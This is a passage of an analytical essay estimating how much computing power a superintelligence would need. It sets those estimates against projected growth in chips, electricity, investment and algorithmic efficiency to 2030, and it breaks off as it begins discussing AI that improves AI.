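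Ord and Naam may be describing the same swarms. Ord regards a swarm as another way of using more inference compute, and Naam notes that scores often rise roughly logarithmically with the computing spent on a single answer. Suppose ten times as many tokens add five points to a single agent's score. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, ten times as many agents are equivalent to three to five times as many tokens, and would add 2.5 to 3.5 points. Even with λ in that range, the gains on Naam's ladder would be logarithmic, mostly because any kind of inference compute brings logarithmic gains on such a test.

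But they draw different conclusions from this. According to Clark, Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, because at the value he found, swarms might make an intelligence explosion more likely.

### Whether the returns will stay this low

Many of the models in team experiments learned to solve problems alone. Understanding AI suggests that λ may rise as companies get better at training agents to work together. λ could also be higher in AI research than in Ord's tests, because sharing works best on long tasks where agents can check their progress, and much AI research is like that.

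Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, expected people to need a long time to work out how to organise agents. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he writes that he was wrong because AI can learn to organise work. He bases this partly on his own experience with AI products, and good organisation doesn't remove steps that have to happen in order. But his conclusion does weaken any forecast that treats today's coordination losses as permanent.

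Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* accepts that large gains require tasks that split into parts with little shared context. It predicts that most economically relevant tasks will split this way, especially since agents can exchange some context as they work. Even if that is right, adding agents may not help much with the problems Naam has in mind. A company can divide a thousand customer accounts among a thousand agents, but a single agent might have to develop a new concept in physics.

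Speed can also turn into capability. A swarm that runs experiments on how to improve AI may make the next model smarter, even though its own members don't improve. Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up of AI research soon, though he hasn't ruled out a threefold one. Under Amdahl's law, threefold is the limit if a third of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, can't go any faster. That would still be important, because a developer could make three years of progress in one and then run its agents on a much better model. Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence is therefore useful for a single problem, but much less useful for research that produces the next generation of agents.

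Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is unsure how much the returns from agent swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving steadily.

### A million average thinkers and one exceptional one

Suppose an exceptional thinker has a 50% chance of solving a problem within a year. If an average thinker's chance is one in a million, then a million average thinkers working independently have a 63% chance. If an average thinker's chance is one in a billion, the million together have a 0.1% chance. Whether the million do better than the exceptional thinker depends on how quickly the chance of success falls as ability decreases, and it probably falls faster on harder problems.

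Both individuals and a large collaboration contributed to research on gaps between prime numbers. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer who had worked alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. An open online collaboration called Polymath8 refined his method and reduced that bound to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, then reached 600 with a different method, and Terence Tao independently found a similar idea. The collaboration then used the new method to reduce the bound to 246.

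The group improved Zhang's bound by a factor of about 15,000, but both changes of method came from individuals. The group's members were skilled mathematicians, not average thinkers, and they might have found Maynard's method themselves in time. Zhang and Maynard also worked in a field where many people with different training pursued different hunches. Their success gives some support to the idea that breakthroughs come from diverse communities, and a million copies of one model would be much less diverse.

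Exceptional human thinkers are rare, so a country that wants more research usually has to hire more ordinary researchers. An AI developer can copy its best model instead. Dario Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" describes millions of minds, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, and Naam points out that each mind's ability is crucial to the idea. A better model may need more computing power, so the same chips may support fewer copies. But with λ = 0.5, a swarm with a tenth as many copies still works about a third as fast, so a developer could gain by replacing ten agents with one that is a little more than three times as productive.

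## How much computing power a superintelligence would need

Nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need. No theory connects a number of operations to a level of intelligence, so every estimate extrapolates from something that already exists, usually the human brain or AI models. The estimates differ by many powers of ten, partly because some are for running a system and others are for training one. Running a system takes some number of operations per second (FLOP/s) for as long as it works, whereas training takes a total number of operations (FLOP) once. A system that needs little computing power to run could still take an enormous amount of computation to train.

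### Estimates from the human brain

An estimate can start from the human brain, the only thing known to have human intelligence. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusts most is to count the signals that neurons pass to each other. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where this happens, and each passes 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second (FLOP/s) to match the brain.

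Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already do, such as the retina, and calculated how much computing the brain's energy supply could physically support. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum may be lower because the brain's methods may not be the most efficient.

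A leading data-centre chip now performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. If Carlsmith is right, developers could run a human-level mind on one or a few such chips, but they lack the software. He warns that the right software may be very hard to create, and that a computer also needs enough memory and must move data fast enough.

A person also has to learn. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so the brain's total over that time is

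10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 s ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, roughly 500 times what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use in thirty years. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain would use only a fifth as much as Grok 4's training. Yet Grok 4 cannot do everything that a capable thirty-year-old can. Either the brain does far more computing than Carlsmith thinks, or present training methods use computing much less efficiently than brains do. The second explanation seems more likely, because a language model has to be trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

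But thirty years may be the wrong period to count, since evolution had shaped the brain long before the person was born. Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, allowed for this in a 2020 draft report that set out several "biological anchors", or estimates of the computation needed to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her lifetime anchor is the 10^24 FLOP above. Her evolution anchor is the total for every animal nervous system since neurons first appeared, about 10^41 FLOP. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of the weight went to anchors in between, based on how much computation it would take to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size with the methods of 2020.

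The evolution anchor is close to a worst case. Evolution was not directed toward intelligence, and it could test a change only as animals bred. Engineers can measure progress directly and should need far fewer trials. If they did need 10^41 FLOP, that would be 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4, more than any foreseeable supply of chips could provide.

These estimates are for one human-level mind, but a superintelligence under the DeepMind definition must do the work of about 100,000 expert brains at once. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that would take 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 data-centre chips running at full capacity. Matching eight billion people would take eight billion chips. These calculations assume that a superintelligence is equivalent to many human minds, so a system with better ideas could need less computing power. The figures suggest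 that, with software as efficient as the brain, a superintelligence that meets the DeepMind definition would fit in a large data centre of the kind companies already own.

### Whether a gaming computer could be enough

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks the requirement is far smaller. He predicts that somebody will eventually discover a learning algorithm like the brain's, and that a developer could then train a human-level AI from scratch on about one consumer gaming chip. He expects this to take a thousand times less computing than training the language models of 2022. Since GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, his estimate implies about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which ten data-centre chips could perform in a little over three weeks. Getting from there to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research, because developers could add neurons,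 speed the system up and copy it.

His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and brains that evolved on the African savannah later invented farming, science and computers. So he infers that a fairly simple and very general algorithm exists, although nobody knows how it works. He doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence with any amount of computing power.

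In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run such a system at human speed, with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers had spent a few years refining the method. He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but chooses values near the low end, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, about what the PC's graphics chip can do. He then argues that the requirement may be a hundred times lower still, because a computer does not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would need vastly more steps to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication.

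Few people go this far, though Yudkowsky has written that he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually fit AGI onto a home computer from 1995. For a system five years after the first AGI, the median forecast from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Byrnes's ceiling.

Readers who know more about chips than Byrnes have disputed his arithmetic. One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that graphics chips reach their top speed only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others. Just moving the data for 10^14 synapses would take about 100 gaming chips. A computer engineer who works on chips for running AI models estimates that 960 data-centre chips would be needed, costing about $24 million. Byrnes replies that good software would not copy the brain's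 wiring connection by connection. He did raise his estimate of the information an adult brain stores from 10 gigabytes to perhaps 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Even the 960-chip estimate is less than a thousandth of the "millions" that Amodei expects.

Finding the algorithm is a bigger problem for Byrnes's argument, because evolution did the searching in the brain's case. He thinks a small team could work out by trial and error whatever fine-tuning people inherit. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, which limits how much evolution could pass on. But even a short set of instructions can take an enormous search to find, as a twenty-character password can.

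Much of what people can do also comes from culture. A brain with the right algorithm but no teachers would not invent much in thirty years. If 100 billion people have lived for thirty years on average, their brains performed around 10^35 FLOP in total, and modern knowledge is the result. An AI could learn that knowledge by reading, as students do, without repeating all the computation. But this would only bring it level with well-educated people, and going far beyond them might take many more lifetimes of thought, by many copies or one very fast one.

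Nobody has the algorithm. Byrnes acknowledges that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced it, and he guesses it is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. He responds to the objection that somebody would have found it by now with examples of simple ideas that arrived late, such as wheels on suitcases. This is a fair reply to anyone who says such an algorithm cannot exist, but it gives no reason to expect one soon.

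A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* also objects that the first version of a new algorithm would probably be crude, so it would first become useful on a very large cluster. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with far more hardware would have trained a system that could automate much of AI research. The commenter estimates from DeepMind's Go programs that going from skilled-human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. Byrnes had argued in 2023 that a university group or start-up might get there first, because most experiments happen on small clusters.

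The commenter is more convincing about who would build superintelligence first, since companies with huge clusters can try a promising algorithm as soon as they hear of it. But this only concerns the most likely way it would first be built. If Byrnes is right about the algorithm, superintelligence does not strictly require large resources.

### What present methods seem to require

Estimates based on current AI models are much higher. In a January 2025 statement quoted by Ord, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips and "tens of billions of dollars (at least)". A million chips, each working at 40% of a capacity of 10^15 FLOP/s, would perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, seven times Epoch's estimate for training Grok 4. Three million chips would perform about 10^28. The training run could be smaller, because developers also need chips to run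 experiments and serve customers.

Amodei's statement is a forecast, and he doesn't calculate how much intelligence the money would buy, though he knows the costs of training better than almost anyone. The forecast comes from an essay in favour of restricting chip exports to China, and the case for restrictions is stronger if powerful AI needs many chips.

Scaling laws are the nearest thing to such a calculation. When a language model trains, it predicts the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it does. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, roughly as

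loss ∝ compute^(−0.05).

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord explains that halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much computing, or about a million times. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed at every level of loss, but he thinks they leave the shape of the curve unchanged. He writes that in most of computer science, people would take such a relationship as a sign that a problem was intractable. He told 80,000 Hours that developers have managed one such halving and might manage another, but that a third is probably "game over".

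The figure is correct for loss, but loss is a poor measure of intelligence. OpenAI used about 70 times as much computing for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. By the formula, each increase should have reduced the loss by only about 19%, yet each new model was obviously more capable. Ord makes the same comparison, though he takes it as evidence of how much computing each visible improvement requires.

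Loss also has a floor, because even a perfect model can't always predict whether the next word in a letter is "Tuesday" or "Thursday". DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 estimated this floor and fitted a separate curve to the avoidable error above it. On that curve, halving the avoidable error takes roughly a hundred times as much computing, far less than a million times as much. Scaling laws can show how fast the need for computing grows as loss falls, but they can't show how much a superintelligence would need, because neither curve identifies the loss at which a model becomes superintelligent.

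Ord accepts that the value of AI might grow faster than its accuracy. A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes may be able to finish a whole job instead of half of it, which is worth far more. OpenAI has published graphs in which its computing and its revenue both roughly tripled each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord replies that more revenue probably paid for more chips, rather than more chips producing more revenue. That seems right, and one company's revenue wouldn't show how much a superintelligence would cost anyway.

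Developers have increasingly turned to inference compute and to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts. Ord finds that reinforcement learning has especially poor returns. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reader's commentary, he calculates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. In the discussion thread, he guesses that developers can still increase reinforcement learning about a hundredfold. By his calculation, that would help only about as much as a ninefold increase in inference compute.

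He expects the boost to AI from extra computing to be about half as important as it has been since 2020, but he does not conclude that progress will stop. He allows that somebody may find a new way to use chips that starts another period of rapid gains.

Two replies dispute how much of a burden inference costs are. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the price of any given level of ability falls rapidly, so a result that is very expensive today may soon be cheap. It adds that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that costs can rise simply because the tasks are larger. If a model spends ten times as much on a task that would take a person ten times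 as long, it is no less efficient than before, so costs are a problem only when they rise relative to what a person would charge.

Both replies weaken the claim that AI labour will become too expensive for everyday use. They matter less for a first superintelligence, whose builders might be willing to pay an extremely high price for a single answer. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes proof.

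In 2026, extra inference compute brought little improvement in some cases, while new models brought large gains. Wang and colleagues' single agents hardly improved when given twice as much time. But GPT-6 Astra easily plays games that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at, and OpenAI's unreleased mathematical model solved 90 leading open problems on a small average budget. Developers publish too little about their training runs for outsiders to tell how much of these gains came from extra computing power and how much from better methods. The strong results in 2026 also don't refute Ord, who predicted that any appreciable slowdown would begin in 2027 or later.

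### A cluster that can train a model can run a swarm

If superintelligence does take a huge training run, its developer will also have the means to run a huge number of agents. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The cluster must perform

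6 × N × (3 × 10^13) / (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2.1 × 10^7 × N operations per second.

One agent that writes 50 tokens a second needs 2 × N × 50 = 100 × N operations per second. Dividing the first figure by this one gives about 208,000 agents. N cancels out, so although a larger model needs a larger cluster, that cluster can still run about 200,000 copies. Fifty tokens a second is a realistic speed, since the agents working on Navier–Stokes averaged at least 41.

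In practice the number of agents could be much smaller. During training, chips process all the tokens of a document at once, but a model has to write its tokens one after another, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If they worked at a tenth of their training efficiency, the cluster would run about 20,000 agents. Agents also read far more than they write. In their pilot, Yang and Shi found that agents read 57 tokens for every token they wrote. At that ratio, the number would drop to about 3,600 if the model had to process everything afresh. Developers avoid most of this repeated processing by storing the results of earlier reading, though these take up memory that other agents could use.

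Other changes would raise the number of copies. A developer who trained the same model on twice as much text in the same 100 days would need a cluster twice as large, which could run twice as many.

If Ord's range for λ held for 200,000 agents, they would finish a job between about 450 and 5,300 times as fast as one agent, not 200,000 times as fast. A company would probably also want some of its chips for customers and for training the next model.

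Running a swarm can take very little computing power compared with training its members. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, writing the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes work would take about 1/700 of the operations used in training. So even a swarm of 10,000 agents may use only a small part of the resources behind its result.

The ratio would be much lower for a system like the one Byrnes imagines. In the example above, training takes as much computing as running one agent for about 57,000 years. Byrnes points out that a person can become a competent engineer after only about 20 years of running one brain. He expects a future developer to compress those years into a couple of weeks. A cluster that could do so could then run about 500 copies at human speed, which is a sizable group but not a huge number of agents.

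The need for many agents and the need for large resources are therefore not independent. A developer with enough chips to train a very large model can use the same chips to run many agents, so multiplying the probabilities of meeting each need would underestimate the chance of superintelligence. If the first superintelligence runs as 200,000 copies, that number may only reflect the size of the cluster that trained it, and one copy might have been enough.

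The table sets out the estimates. They do not all refer to the same level of ability, and only Amodei's comes with a budget.

| Method | Date | Estimate | Assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals in one brain (Carlsmith) | 2020 | About 10^15 FLOP/s to run a human-level mind | Developers have the right software | Nobody has that software |
| One human lifetime (Cotra) | 2020 | About 10^24 FLOP to train | An AI can learn as efficiently as a person | Leaves out evolution's search |
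| All of evolution (Cotra) | 2020 | About 10^41 FLOP to train | Developers must repeat evolution's search | Engineers can search far more efficiently |
| Brain-like algorithm (Byrnes) | 2023 and 2025 | At most 10^14 FLOP/s to run, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train | The brain's algorithm is simple enough to discover | Nobody has found it, and early versions may need far more |
| Developer's forecast (Amodei) | 2025 | Millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars | Present methods continue to improve | Includes no calculation of the need |
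| Scaling law (Ord) | 2025, from 2020 data | A million times more computing for each halving of loss | Loss keeps following the 2020 curve | Loss does not measure intelligence |
| Copies per training cluster | 2026 | About 200,000 agents | 30 trillion tokens, 100 days, 50 tokens a second | Memory limits could cut the number tenfold or more |

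## Whether that much computing power will be available

The supply of AI chips is growing quickly, and the computing power needed for any given ability is falling quickly. A requirement that nobody could meet in 2026 may therefore be easy to meet a few years later. Developers can already meet some of the estimated requirements.

### How fast the supply is growing

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It belongs to SpaceXAI, which trained Grok 4 when it was called xAI. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2's capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia chips introduced in 2022 that each perform about 10^15 operations a second. The largest sites have nearly a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. By January 2028, Meta's Hyperion should have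 the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s.

Colossus 2 would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days with its chips working at 40% of their capacity. That is ten times the compute used to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. Later models have probably taken more, but developers rarely publish the totals. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, the largest run of late 2026 would take around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which Colossus 2 could perform within 100 days.

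Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100 equivalents of computing power worldwide at the end of 2025 and found that the total was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. Sales of new chips are growing more slowly than the total. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will gradually slow to match, but the total would still reach about 2.2 billion H100 equivalents by the end of 2030, about 45 times the 2026 figure.

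Training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. Part of its growth has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI estimates have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waited could start with better chips and algorithms. Leading developers will probably reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster or trained one model across several sites.

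Most of the growth in computing supply comes from rising spending and would stop if spending stopped rising. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, estimates that the industry is investing about $600 billion in AI this year. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending of all kinds, 77% more than in 2025. A dollar spent on AI chips also buys about 49% more computing each year. Together, these two increases would multiply the computing bought by about 2.6 (1.77 × 1.49), close to the 2.5-fold growth in computing sold.

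### How fast the need is falling

Researchers have measured the gains from better algorithms in several ways, with estimates ranging from about threefold to about 60-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues collect most of the estimates in the table. The highest comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who published it on the forum LessWrong in December 2025.

| What researchers held fixed | What fell | Yearly fall |
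|---|---|---|
| The best image-recognition score of 2012 | Training compute | 3-fold |
| Scores across many benchmarks | Training compute | 6-fold |
| Benchmark scores of openly available models | Cost of running the model, from better algorithms alone | 3-fold |
| Benchmark scores | Price to the customer | 5- to 10-fold |
| Scores in reasoning, mathematics and science | Price to the customer | 13-fold |
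| A level that a leading model has already reached | Training compute of later models | About 60-fold |

Prices fall faster than computing needs because they also reflect cheaper chips, more efficient data centres and competition between sellers. Scher's figure is so high because he measured how quickly other developers catch up. Developers trying to match an existing model know that the goal is possible, often know which methods worked, and can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Nobody can copy a superintelligence before one exists, so the estimates of threefold to sixfold are a better guide to the first one. But those estimates are also based on abilities that AI already had, and the trend might not hold for new ones.

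How quickly other developers catch up affects how widely an ability spreads. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that lag stayed short, others would soon follow the first superintelligence, even if its developer had spent far more than anyone else could afford.

Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that the cost of running a fixed job falls fourfold each year. At OpenAI's public prices, the computing behind the Navier–Stokes proof and its related projects would have cost about $15 million. At that rate of decline, the same job would cost about $59,000 after four years and about $14 after ten. But the hardest jobs people attempt may become more expensive, because people will move on to harder problems and use more agents for longer.

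The price of computing has also stopped falling for some customers. Wiblin notes that a given amount of computing became about 30% cheaper each year over the past decade, but the rent for an H100 rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. The rent is now slightly higher than it was two years ago, even though newer chips are much better and far more numerous. He thinks demand is growing faster than supply. Epoch's 49% yearly improvement doesn't contradict this, because it measures what buyers of new chips get for their money, not what renters pay. But a customer with a fixed budget can't count on computing getting cheaper every year.

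### Genewein's billionfold projection

Tim Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, expects cheap computing to bring "cognitive industrialization", in which thinking becomes a standard product that businesses can buy in bulk. His calculation, which the longer DeepMind report sets out, multiplies three yearly growth factors:

1.5 (computing per dollar) × 2.5 (investment) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25.

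He rounds this down to a factor of 10 per year. Over ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10^10, so for every agent the world can run today, it could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people.

The cost of a fixed job depends only on better chips and better algorithms. Together they give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which the report rounds down to 4. A job that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost

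$1,000,000,000 / 4^10 ≈ $954

in ten years. The arithmetic is correct. If chips stopped getting cheaper and only algorithms improved, the same job would cost about $17,000, which is still a fall of more than 99.99%.

The projected number of agents rests on several assumptions:

- All three trends last another decade.
- Algorithms make models cheaper to run about as quickly as they make them cheaper to train.
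- The agents are no more capable than today's, because better ones may need more computing each.
- Developers use the new chips mainly to run agents, and not for research or for training new models.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and expect some of the extra computing to go elsewhere. They describe tenfold annual growth as near the low end of published estimates, but the newest supply figures suggest that it may be too high. Epoch's figure for growth in computing sold, which includes improvements in chips, is 2.5-fold a year. The comparable figure from Genewein and colleagues, combining chips and investment, is 3.75-fold. With threefold algorithmic progress, Epoch's figure gives effective growth of about 7.5-fold a year, which would multiply the number of agents by almost 4,000 by the end of 2030 and by about 560 million in a decade.

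Genewein also gives a more cautious estimate. He thinks the number of available agents could grow more than 1,000-fold by 2030 and more than a billionfold within ten years, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Что будет после AGI*. This estimate allows for a realistic limit on building data centres and a more speculative limit on how efficient algorithms can become, according to HeadTopics' *ジェネワイン氏が警鐘*, a Japanese account of the essay. But it is only ten times lower than the main projection, and it still assumes a decade without much of a slowdown, because growing a billionfold in ten years takes nearly eightfold growth every year. The 2030 figure is much safer, because growth of about 5.4-fold a year would reach it by the end of that year.

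A thousand times as many agents would work less than a thousand times as fast on a shared job, and only 32 to 126 times as fast if Ord's range for λ applied to such large groups. Genewein believes that faster and more numerous agents might be enough for some forms of superintelligence once AGI exists. But according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, he also cautions that some problems may need new discoveries rather than more computing.

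### Electricity and chips

Electricity may run short first. At Colossus 2's power use per unit of computing, 2.2 billion H100 equivalents would use nearly 1,500 gigawatts, around 40% of the world's average electricity consumption. If the computing that chips do per watt improved by 40% a year, roughly the long-run trend, the total would be about 400 gigawatts by the end of 2030, still about four fifths of average US consumption. The world adds enough generating capacity to cover that, but China builds a large share of the new capacity. Most AI data centres are in the United States, where the electricity supply grows much more slowly.

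Developers can get around a slow electricity grid by installing gas turbines and batteries at their own sites, as the builders of Colossus did, or by putting new data centres in countries with spare power. A single huge training run needs much less power than all the world's AI chips combined. In 2024, Epoch AI studied power, chips, data and communication delays, and judged that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. So a power shortage would limit the number of AI copies in use before it prevented a much larger training run.

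Making the chips is also difficult. Wiblin estimates that the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows only 20% a year. The supply of AI computing power has grown faster because AI chips take a rising share of the machines' output and each new design does more computing. Once AI chips take nearly all of that output, only more machines and better designs can increase the supply. If designs improved 1.5-fold a year, sales of computing power would then grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The world's stock would grow 16-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, rather than 45-fold.

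AI chips also need very fast memory, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. New memory factories take years to build. In the meantime, these companies can shift production from phone and laptop memory to AI memory, and AI developers can store a model's numbers less precisely to save space. A memory shortage is therefore more likely to raise prices and delay projects than to limit computing power permanently.

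### Investors' patience

Wiblin estimates that data centres built with $600 billion a year would need to earn about $600 billion a year in revenue, because chips don't last long. In July, he expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of 2026. Even if they do, the industry needs much more revenue to justify its spending, which is still rising. If investors decided the revenue would not come, they could cut their funding within months.

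But the companies' finances have improved. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models, meaning the share of revenue left after paying for the computing, rose from 38% to more than 70% in the year to May 2026. Many AI chips are still in full use six to eight years after they were made, which gives their owners longer to recover the cost. Wiblin concludes that the industry could become profitable without superintelligence if current trends continue for another couple of years.

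A financial crash would also leave the chips in place. Telecom companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s and many went bankrupt, but other companies bought the cables cheaply and used them for years. AI chips lose value much faster than fibre, but someone trying to build superintelligence after a crash could still rent many of them at low prices.

### Physical limits

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for making AI models run on less hardware, argues that growth in computing power will soon meet physical limits. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) points out that a computer must move numbers between its memory and its processor as well as calculate with them. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient but do much less for moving data. He thinks performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from improvements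 designers can make only once or a few times, such as using less precise numbers. Since steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources, he expected only one or two more years of useful scaling.

The data fit only part of Dettmers's argument. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips came to dominate spending. Progress would come in such bursts if it depended on occasional new tricks, but a doubling is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. Dan Fu, who works on making AI software run efficiently, replied to Dettmers the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He argued that models use much less of a chip's capacity than they could, and that the models of 2025 did not yet reflect the newest and largest clusters.

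The brain also shows that physics allows much more efficient computing. It runs on about 20 watts, while Colossus 2 needs about 670 watts for each H100 equivalent. If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match a brain, it does more than 30 times as much useful computing per watt as Colossus 2. Engineers may need decades to match that efficiency, so Dettmers could still be right about the next few years.

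### Ord's expected slowdown

Ord's prediction of an appreciable slowdown from 2027 is mainly about how much extra computing power improves AI, not how many chips there will be. His reasoning implies that progress could slow even if companies built every data centre they have planned. It has not slowed so far. The best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

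The difference between 14 and 6 points partly supports Ord, because it suggests that much of the recent progress came from one new method. If developers use up the gains from that method, the index could return to a slower pace, though they could also find another method, as they did in 2024. The next two years should be a good test, because training runs will probably reach their maximum useful length around when Ord expects progress to slow.

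### What would be within reach by 2030

The table shows how much computing power the world would have at the end of 2030, compared with the end of 2026, if various trends continued or stopped. The figures don't account for chips wearing out. About 70% of the capacity in use at the end of 2026 will have been added during that year, so four more years of buying at the same rate would multiply the stock by almost four.

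| What happens from 2027 to 2030 | Physical computing | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Computing sold grows 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 45 times | About 3,600 times |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level, but chips and algorithms keep improving | 9.5 times | About 770 times |
| Spending stays level and chips stop improving, but algorithms keep improving | 3.8 times | About 310 times |
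| Spending stays level, and neither chips nor algorithms improve | 3.8 times | 3.8 times |
| Nobody buys more chips, and algorithms stop improving | No change | No change |

Algorithms affect the amount of effective compute more than chips do. Even if spending levelled off in 2027, threefold yearly improvements in algorithms would multiply effective compute by 81 in four years. Progress in algorithms is also less certain than the number of chips, partly because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

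The world already has enough computing power to meet several of the estimates of what a superintelligence would need. Byrnes's gaming chip is easy to obtain, and many companies could afford even the 960 data-centre chips that one of his critics calculated. The 100,000 chips for the DeepMind definition would take up less than a tenth of Colossus 2. Amodei's "millions of chips" and tens of billions of dollars are within the means of the largest companies. In each case, the software or the training method is still missing.

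When other thresholds are reached depends on how fast computing power grows. If sales keep growing and the largest cluster keeps its present share of the world's computing power, a 100-day training run in 2030 could use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which matches Epoch's 2024 estimate. With the same share, it could use only about 2 × 10^28 FLOP if spending levels off and chips stop improving. Even if sales keep growing, the world would not have the eight billion H100 equivalents needed to match all of humanity until 2032. The millionfold increase in computing power that Ord calculates for each halving of a model's loss would arrive around 2033 at 7.5-fold growth a year.

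None of the trends in the table would make Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP attainable. Even counting the gains from better algorithms, the largest training run of 2030 would be several billion times too small.

The best and worst cases differ by a factor of about 3,600, which is small compared with the disagreement about how much computing a superintelligence needs. Developers already have far more than enough if Byrnes is right, but they would not have enough in any of these cases if they had to repeat evolution's search. Whether the trends hold until 2030 matters only if the requirement is between what developers have now and a few thousand times that amount.

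## Whether AI that improves AI can do without more resources

Better algorithms raise effective compute just as new chips do, and AI systems already do part of the research behind these algorithms. If they did all of it, a developer with a few thousand times too little effective compute for superintelligence might make up the difference without buying more chips. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms keep accelerating AI progress with a fixed number of chips. If such an explosion is possible, developers' current chips might be enough for superintelligence, even if today's algorithms would need far more.

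A software explosion would still involve many agents. In most models of it, better algorithms speed up research by letting the same chips run more AI researchers.

### A model of AI improving itself

The usual model gives the pace of software progress, apart from a constant, as

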